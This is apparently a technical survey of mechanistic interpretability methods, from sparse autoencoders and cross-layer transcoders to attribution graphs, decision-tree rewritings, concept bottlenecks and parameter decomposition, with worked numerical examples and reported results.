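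In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) built a baseline from random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, without using the original activation. Compared with this baseline, the damage from SAE errors was no longer unusually high. Standard SAEs thus seem to do about as much harm as other errors of the same size in realistic directions. This makes the errors less mysterious but does not reduce their size. It also means that training on squared error had not confined them to harmless directions.

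### Training on more than squared error

One remedy is to include the model's output in the training loss. According to Deshpande, Braun and colleagues did this in 2024 with "end-to-end" SAEs, which they trained on the reconstruction loss plus the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. Karvonen later found that briefly fine-tuning an ordinary SAE on both losses gives much of the benefit with less compute.

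*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that end-to-end SAEs generally have high squared error but low KL divergence, so a poor reconstruction of an activation can still largely preserve the model's output. When the researchers stretched the error vectors of these SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. Even a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the later layers compute the output in the usual way, because they receive a noticeably different activation.

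*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary training neglects features that have small values but strongly influence the output, and uses gradients to account for that influence.

Deshpande's own method is designed to preserve information that a new linear model could read from the activations. For any quantity, such as whether each token in a batch is part of a name, one linear model can be fitted to predict it from the original activations and another from the reconstructions. The training loss penalises the difference between the two models' predictions, averaged over many random quantities, along with the usual squared error.

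The squared error is still necessary because this penalty ignores rotations. If an SAE applied the same rotation to every activation, a new linear model could still extract the same information, but the language model's later layers could not use the rotated activations correctly.

Deshpande compared three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, with one SAE in each pair trained with the penalty and the other without it. The penalty reduced the difference between the linear models' predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%, but it reduced squared error by only 0.06% to 0.31%. This confirms that SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction loss can preserve different information in a real language model, as Deshpande had proved for two dimensions.

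The penalty clearly helped for 67% to 69% of random target quantities and clearly hurt for 9% to 10%. On ordinary text, KL divergence fell by 1% to 3%. But on a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAE. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, the penalty did not make concepts easier to detect from a few latents.

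### Using SAEs for discovery

These losses matter less if the aim is to find new concepts rather than reproduce the whole activation, and Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on these grounds. They accept that SAEs often do badly when researchers already know which concept they want. In one study of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. In another study, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model talk about a chosen subject. Partly because of such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

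Peng and colleagues point out that the reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so SAEs are at a disadvantage in these comparisons. But an SAE can provide a long list of candidate concepts to look for, which a classifier for a chosen concept can't do. Researchers can then check which candidates predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. They can test a promising candidate on new headlines without the SAE, so the finding doesn't depend on how completely the SAE reconstructed the activations.

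This defence covers only the concepts that an SAE finds. If no latent for deception activates, the concept may still be present in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a concept can be split among several latents or absorbed into a more specific one, so an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent. The latents also vary between training runs. Delisle and Tan cite a study of Llama-3-8B in which only 30% of latents matched across runs, and in their own experiments the bypass did little to improve the matching rate for the whole dictionary.

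In an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues reach no single verdict on whether SAEs work. They separate four questions that researchers often treat as one: whether an SAE recovers the true features, whether the descriptions of those features are accurate, whether the model uses the features, and whether the features are useful for a task. They recommend starting with an ordinary classifier when the target is known, and with direct changes to activations when the aim is to control the output. In one benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language, direct changes scored 84.5 and an SAE method scored 42.3, although the two methods were applied at different layers. They consider SAEs more promising when researchers want to reuse one set of features for many questions.

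Even a successful experiment on a feature can mislead researchers about the mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing one direction in its activations. The direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed the signal from the first part to the second, changing the answer through a route the model had not been using.

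## Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. To trace that computation, researchers need an interpretable replacement for it. Most use transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, as the one in Olah's toy model does.

### Transcoders

A Transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, using a set of weights called the attention pattern to determine how much each head takes from each token. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons, processes each token's vector separately.

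A transcoder replaces the MLP. Its encoder reads the MLP's input and activates a few features (the equivalent of an SAE's latents), and its decoder adds up one direction per active feature to predict the MLP's output. The direct connection between transcoder features in successive layers is a fixed number, the dot product of the first feature's output direction and the second feature's input direction. SAEs placed before and after the MLP would still have its neurons between them, so the effect of one SAE feature on another would depend on the input in complicated ways. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for three language models were at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

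In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature amounts at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) because several layers often repeat or strengthen the same feature. On one prompt about capital cities, per-layer transcoders produced a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT needed only features in the first layer.

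A CLT needs a separate decoder for every pair of layers, so training one takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that it would take about 210 hours on an H100 (a chip for training AI models) for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

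The replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstruction for each MLP's output and computes attention as usual. Each layer then receives the errors of earlier layers, which were not present when the CLT was trained. On a varied set of prompts, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time.

The researchers chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar result for GPT-2 Small, with 59% token accuracy and 79 active features. Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), per-layer transcoders for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched its top token 98.7% of the time, but only on prompts for the tasks under study.

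*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found the same kind of accumulation in an image model. Replacing only the late layers kept performance close to the original model's, but replacing all layers for all parts of the image lowered performance.

### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

A replacement whose output fails to match the model's half the time is a poor guide to how the model processed a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and the divisors it uses to normalise activations, and treat both as constants. At every layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the MLP's real output minus the CLT's reconstruction. The local replacement model's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly.

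Suppose an MLP's output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 3. Adding an error term of 2 makes the total match the MLP's output exactly. If the transcoder had predicted 0, an error term of 5 would also have made the match exact. But the error term is a constant taken from one prompt. On another prompt, where the MLP's output is 6 and the transcoder predicts 5, adding the error term of 2 would give 7 instead of 6.

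The local replacement model therefore matches the original network exactly for a single input, but only because it includes error terms for whatever the transcoders miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes the exact match to these error terms.

### Reading and scoring an attribution graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, features affect one another linearly up to each feature's activation threshold. The attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection from $s$ to $t$. The values of a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its value before the threshold.

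For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The attribution graph for this prompt contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers prune it by removing the less influential nodes. The graph for another acronym had 236 nodes after light pruning and 55 at the default setting. Researchers then group similar features by hand, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge probably loses more information.

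Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. Both use the absolute values of the edges, rescaled so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and never passes through an error node.

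Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The completeness score is between 0.5 and 0.8. The replacement score is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, because a path that reaches an error node can't be traced back to the prompt.

On a prompt ending in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues' CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness score (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37. Much of that gap probably comes from the CLT's shorter paths. On the prompt about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step kept a share equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about $0.80^{2.3}=0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}=0.40$. This check is rough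 because it combines two prompts, but it suggests that a CLT can score better largely by using fewer steps, whether or not the network itself uses fewer.

Both scores depend on factors other than reconstruction loss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of CLT, which differ in how they limit the number of active features, on the language model Qwen3-8B.

| Limit on active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
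|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU thresholds with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Shared across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-best scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. Reconstruction was also uneven across layers. When every layer had the same number of features, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19. These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which are almost always the first in a sequence.

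Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the models and prompts differ. All four of these CLTs have higher completeness scores than Ameisen and colleagues' example graph, although they leave more variance unexplained than the CLT used to build that graph. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained.

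### What the error nodes carry

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Other researchers studied error nodes in a circuit of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. In prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to produce a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers measured the model's preference for the correct form on a scale where 1 is the original preference and 0 is the preference with every node set to its average. Setting the error nodes at the last token to their averages in all but the last two layers lowered the score to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised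 it to roughly 0.8.

The error nodes in earlier layers therefore seem to carry much of the information the model needs to compute those features. Averaging them could also disrupt later layers by producing unnatural activations, regardless of what information was lost. But replacing them with error nodes from a matching prompt favoured the other verb form, so they probably contain information specific to the sentence.

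The same project found that an average score can make a circuit look better than it is. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.83 on average over all prompts. Prompts where the model had no strong preference produced extreme values, and removing them lowered the average to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

### Perturbation tests

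The local replacement model may work differently from the original even though the two match exactly on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues test for this by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the attribution graph predicts.

For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, because 98 has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning would give 92, since the last digit of 6 + 6 is 2.

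Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, so only indirect effects provide real evidence. The researchers often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they usually reported the layer range with the largest effect.

Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence given by the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made identical changes to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared how the activations changed. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length about 37 degrees apart would give these figures.

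The agreement worsened with each further layer, and the size of the changes diverged more than their direction. A claim that one feature activates another a layer or two later therefore has much better support than a claim about a long chain. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model would rescale its activations after a change. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test.

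### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the direct effects in these graphs are exact but exclude any effect a feature has on attention patterns.

For some prompts, this omits the most important step. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows only that the model answered B because it attended to the letter B.

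In later work at Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke down the attention scores themselves. Before normalisation, a head's score for looking from one token to another is

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token that is looking, $x_k$ is the residual stream at the token it looks at, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. If an SAE writes each residual stream as a sum of features, a constant and an error, the score becomes a sum of terms that each pair one part of $x_q$ with one part of $x_k$.

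In the first example, the important heads responded to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed those features on "Sally" for 3% to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the important heads usually attended to options where "correct answer" features were active.

The terms add up exactly to the attention score, but some of them contain the SAE's error, so this breakdown also leaves part of the score unexplained. It does not fully explain the attention pattern either, since a token can receive much of a head's attention because the other tokens' scores are low.

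When Kamath and colleagues added attention to the graphs, they switched from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream, because the alternatives accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated them. But this makes the steps through the MLPs nonlinear, so an attribution may hold only very close to the prompt.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) simplifies the model instead of the explanation. After extra training made GPT-2's attention sparse, researchers needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution in their graphs. But those graphs describe the retrained model, not the original GPT-2.

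### A perfect reconstruction with a missing step

A CLT can reconstruct every layer perfectly and still get the mechanism wrong. Researchers demonstrated this in 2026 with a small network that they built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer computes

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

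and the second computes

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 if $a$ and $b$ are equal. The same holds for $g$ and $h$, so the sum of all four is 2 when both pairs differ, and $i$ equals 1 only in that case.

A CLT feature in the first layer can skip the intermediate step. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 for the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. Four features of this kind, one for each input that makes the expression true, give the correct $i$ for every input without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

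The trained CLT learned this kind of shortcut. It reconstructed both layers perfectly for all 16 inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its eight working features, all in the first layer, acted as a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but they kept both steps because their first-layer features could not write to the second layer's output.

Both reconstruction loss and output loss are zero here, but a perturbation reveals the mismatch. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. Setting $e$ to 0 before the second layer changes the network's answer to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+1-1)=0$. The shortcut depends only on the original inputs, so it still gives 1.

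The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on a feature's activation times the length of all its output vectors concatenated into one. If each layer's output needs a vector of length 1, two features that each write to one layer have a total length of 2, but a single feature that writes to both has a length of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. For $N$ layers, the lengths are $N$ and $\sqrt N$. The penalty also flattens out for large values, so the extra outputs add even less to it. A TopK rule limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize extra outputs at all.

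A lookup table usually needs many more features than a step-by-step calculation. But the objective penalises active features, not the size of the dictionary, and each input activates only a few entries of the table.

One reader of the experiment suggested testing the network on inputs other than 1 and −1, where the shortcut might fail. For $a=1.5$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the network gives 0.5, but the four example features above give 0. The researchers liked the idea, but replied that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs. For example, two programs could both multiply every pair of numbers correctly, even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. The reader answered that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

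Another reader asked whether the mismatch matters, since one layer is enough to solve the task. The researchers replied that people use a CLT to learn how the original network solved the task, which it did in two steps. Their position is stronger if the aim is to explain the mechanism, and perturbing $e$ shows that the difference matters even on the original 16 inputs.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

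Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. The same researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small under matched conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the positive contributions grew steadily with depth.

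The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma recites the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Per-layer transcoders found features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". The CLT had no matching features, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

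One reader objected that the CLT might just have missed a feature in this case. The researchers answered that the penalty makes the CLT more likely to miss features of this kind, but agreed they needed more cases. They also accept that the CLT could be right about the licence and the per-layer transcoders wrong. The steering results make that less likely, because they show that the verb features affect the output on varied prompts.

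Later studies partly support this. In Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT, layer 3 had an average of 13.8 active features although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. But the average peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, one of the hardest layers to reconstruct, so this CLT did not have most of its features in the first few layers.

The work that presents the XOR example suggests penalising each layer's output vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$. This suggestion had not been tested. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 found little change in how the active features were spread across layers.

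### Comparing features with neurons

If the original MLP is available, researchers can check a transcoder's mechanism more directly by comparing the Jacobians of the two, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) made this comparison and found a similarity of only about 0.3 at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, on a scale where 1 means the two tables have the same pattern.

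Most of that similarity came from features that closely matched a single MLP neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. These features alone gave about the same score as the whole transcoder, while the rest alone gave about 0.05. Features that matched neurons were also more likely to reappear in a second training run. In a preliminary test on two CLTs, the features that relied most on writing to later layers tended to match neurons least.

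Shabalin and Piotrowski then tried using neurons instead of transcoders, keeping only the most active ones in each layer. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they found that the neurons did worse than transcoders at both reconstruction and matching the model's output. But after they added one trained linear map to each layer's output, the neurons gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders, though they still left more variance unexplained. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

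Transcoders were better than neurons at isolating specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. A graph that includes every neuron has no error nodes and a replacement score of exactly 1, but it is much harder to read. Individual neurons can be as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but not over their full range.

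## Exact rewritings of a trained network

Some of the methods described so far match a network exactly, but only by including a remainder that nobody can interpret, such as the complement in a concept explanation or the error nodes in an attribution graph. One can also rewrite the whole network in another form that gives the same output for every input, but the new form may be no easier to understand than the original.

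### Gradient times input

A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. For any given input, each neuron therefore multiplies its sum by 1 (on) or by 0 (off). Let $W_1,\dots,W_L$ be the weight matrices of a network without biases, which are constants that most networks add to each sum. Let $D_\ell(x)$ be the matrix with layer $\ell$'s ones and zeros on its diagonal. Then

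$$f(x)=W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1\,x=M(x)\,x$$

Except at the boundaries where a neuron switches on or off, a small enough change in $x$ leaves all the ones and zeros as they were. The matrix $M(x)$ is then constant around $x$, so the network is linear there and $M(x)$ is its gradient. The boundaries have no volume, so at almost every input a single output score equals the gradient times the input:

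$$f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x=\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

For example, let $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At the input $(3,1)$ both neurons are on, and the formula simplifies to $x_1+x_2$. The gradient is $(1,1)$, so the two features contribute 3 and 1, which add up to the output of 4. At $(1,3)$ the first neuron is off, so the formula is $2x_2$ and the contributions are 0 and 6.

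Biases add an offset, so that $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x+b(x)$. If the first neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$ instead, the output at $(3,1)$ is 3. The contributions are still 3 and 1, and the offset is −1. The offset depends on which neurons are on, and no single feature accounts for it. Appending a constant 1 to the input makes the whole expression a product again, but the offset stays separate from the features' contributions, in the column for that constant.

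The sum of the contributions is exact, but the contributions describe only how the network responds to small changes. In the example without biases, $x_1$ contributes 3 at $(3,1)$, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 2 because the first neuron switches off. The gradient of an ordinary image classifier also tends to look grainy, which is one reason researchers designed B-cos networks, whose equivalent of $M(x)$ is easier to read.

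### Networks as decision trees

The on/off pattern can also be read as the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. For the example without biases, a decision tree could first test whether $x_1>x_2$ and then whether $x_2>0$. Its four leaves would hold the formulas $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$, $2x_2$ and $0$. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed how to rewrite any network with piecewise linear activation functions, including convolutional networks, as a decision tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks.

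A network with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, and the tree may need a leaf for each. A network with 64 neurons could have about $1.8\times10^{19}$ patterns. Many patterns may be impossible because they require contradictory conditions, such as a number being both above 1 and below 0. For a small network trained to compute $y=x^2$, Aytekin cut the tree from 16 leaves to 5 without changing any output.

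This pruning helps most when there are few inputs. With two input numbers, 64 neurons in one layer divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions. Every pattern can occur once there are 64 or more input numbers, and even a small photograph has thousands of input numbers. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge.

The questions are also hard to read. In an ordinary decision tree, a question might be whether an applicant's income is above a certain level. Here each question is whether a weighted sum of all the inputs is above a threshold, and for a standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels that sum has 150,528 terms. The weights in questions about later layers also depend on the earlier answers.

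Aytekin concludes that neural networks are interpretable by design and that the idea of the black box is obsolete. This does not follow from the equivalence, which doesn't show that a person can read the tree. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee use a similar equivalence in the opposite direction. They show that $M$ neurons can represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves because the branches share parameters. They present this as an advantage of the network, which is a shorter description than the tree.

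A single path through the tree can still be useful, because it gives an exact linear formula for one input and the inequalities that define where the formula holds. LIME's linear models don't include such inequalities. Someone refused a loan by a small network could use them to check whether the same formula would still apply after a proposed change in income.

Rewriting a network as an exact, finite decision tree requires piecewise linear activation functions. According to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), a tree for any other activation function is only an approximation, and a close one may need many more regions. An exact tree for a smooth function would have to be infinitely wide. Many language models use smooth activation functions, so a finite tree of this kind can only approximate them.

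### Changing the coordinates to concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss* (Wang, Popel and Sulam, 2025) introduced CBM-zero, which rewrites a trained classifier in terms of concepts. It uses an invertible function to map the classifier's activations at some layer to concepts, so the original activations can be recovered exactly. It then expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of concepts, without changing the prediction.

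The algebra is simplest if the map is linear. Let $h$ be the activation, $w\cdot h+b$ a class score, and $c=Ah$ the concept amounts, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. Then

$$w\cdot h+b=\big((A^{-1})^\top w\big)\cdot c+b$$

This holds for every invertible matrix, including a random one. In the toy example from the first section, the activation is $(10,1)$ and the score is $2h_2-1$. Suppose the first concept is $h_1+h_2$ and the second is $h_1-h_2$. Their amounts are 11 and 9, and the score is $11-9-1=1$, which is correct. The names of the concepts don't affect this result, so it would still be correct if someone had called them "stripes" and "wheels" without looking at any images.

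The guarantee therefore covers the predictions but not the names of the concepts. It also doesn't explain how the earlier layers computed the activation. An invertible linear map needs as many coordinates as the activation has, so if a layer has 2,048 numbers and a user has names for 100 concepts, the map needs 1,948 more. The extra coordinates may be necessary for an exact score, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that they are meaningful.

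Wang and colleagues report that CBM-zero is more accurate than other concept models and that its explanations are comparable to theirs. Users can change a concept's activation by hand and recompute the prediction. The new prediction correctly shows how the final step responds to the change, although there may be no real image that would produce the edited activation.

A linear map to concepts followed by a linear classifier is equivalent to a single linear classifier on the original activation. With enough concepts, the combination can be as accurate as that single classifier, whatever the concepts mean. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a "linearity problem" that lets recent concept models bypass their concepts entirely. The paper adds a nonlinear layer between the concepts and the classifier so accuracy better reflects whether the concepts are relevant.

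### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition rewrites the network's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms if training writes them there. The aim is to express the weights as a sum of components so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They train the components to meet three requirements:

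- The components add up to the original weights.
- A few components are enough to reproduce the output for each input.
- Each component is simple, which means that it spans few layers and few directions.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, runs the network with only those components, and trains them to reproduce the original network's output.

The researchers tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compresses five input features into two numbers and then recovers them. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and only the columns for the features present affect the output, so ideally each component would be one column. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but they were only 89% as long as the columns. In a larger network, which compresses 40 features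 into ten numbers, they were 94% as long. The components still added up to the original weights, so the missing part of each column was in other components.

Each APD component is as large as the network itself, so the method takes a lot of memory and compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces these components with rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in a layer's input and produces output along one direction. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance for a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method scales each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the original network's output.

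Random scaling is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Under random scaling, both must therefore count as important.

### What the active components leave out

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They searched for the scalings that most damaged the output, rather than relying only on random ones. The decomposition had about 10,000 working subcomponents, with an average of 205 active for each token.

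Any difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents goes into an extra matrix, so the total equals the original by definition. The total is exact for every input because the extra matrix is part of the weights, whereas an error node in an attribution graph is a constant taken from one prompt.

A list of every subcomponent is too long to explain one prediction, so the explanation is the short list of active ones. Running the model with only those subcomponents does not exactly reproduce the original model. The table gives the model's cross-entropy without the extra matrices. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute at which the original model had the same loss.

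| Subcomponents used | Cross-entropy (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with unimportant ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using only the active subcomponents therefore raises the loss by 0.23 to 0.31 nats, so the model gives the correct next token about 21% to 27% less probability. Splicing in sparse autoencoders raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats in Delisle and Tan's work, but each splice replaced only a single layer's activations. Here the researchers replaced all 24 weight matrices in the four layers.

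Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders trained on the same model. When they replaced all the MLPs, the subcomponents raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. However, they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to reconstruct each layer. When they trained both for the same objectives, the subcomponents were no longer clearly better, although they depended less on the choice of objective.

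The search for damaging scalings, which could change only subcomponents rated as unimportant, gave worse results. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps. Scaling some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the output completely.

The any-combination rule matters because a decomposition can satisfy the other requirements while explaining nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate component for each training text, chosen to produce the right output for that text alone, plus one more component that makes the total equal the original weights. Each text then needs one active component and the output is exact, but the components form a lookup table unrelated to the network's mechanisms. The rule excludes this decomposition because switching on components for other texts would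 ruin the output.

Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since a determined search can exploit slight interference from parts of the network that normally do almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled on how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which combinations of parts people would realistically remove when studying or editing the model.

The subcomponents also don't show how the network combines them. Bushnaq and colleagues use them to draw attribution graphs, but point out that nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph without the model. They changed which emoticons the model predicts by editing a single subcomponent, though they describe this example as cherry-picked.

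A later method, from *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), saves compute by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. Its explanation therefore covers only how the model processes that data.

### Whether a perfect explanation would equal the model

Rudin claims that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. If faithfulness means giving the same outputs, the decision tree is a counterexample, because it computes the same function as the network in a different form and can be produced after training. If faithfulness also requires the same calculation, the claim is closer to the truth, though an explanation could still group or relabel the steps without changing them.

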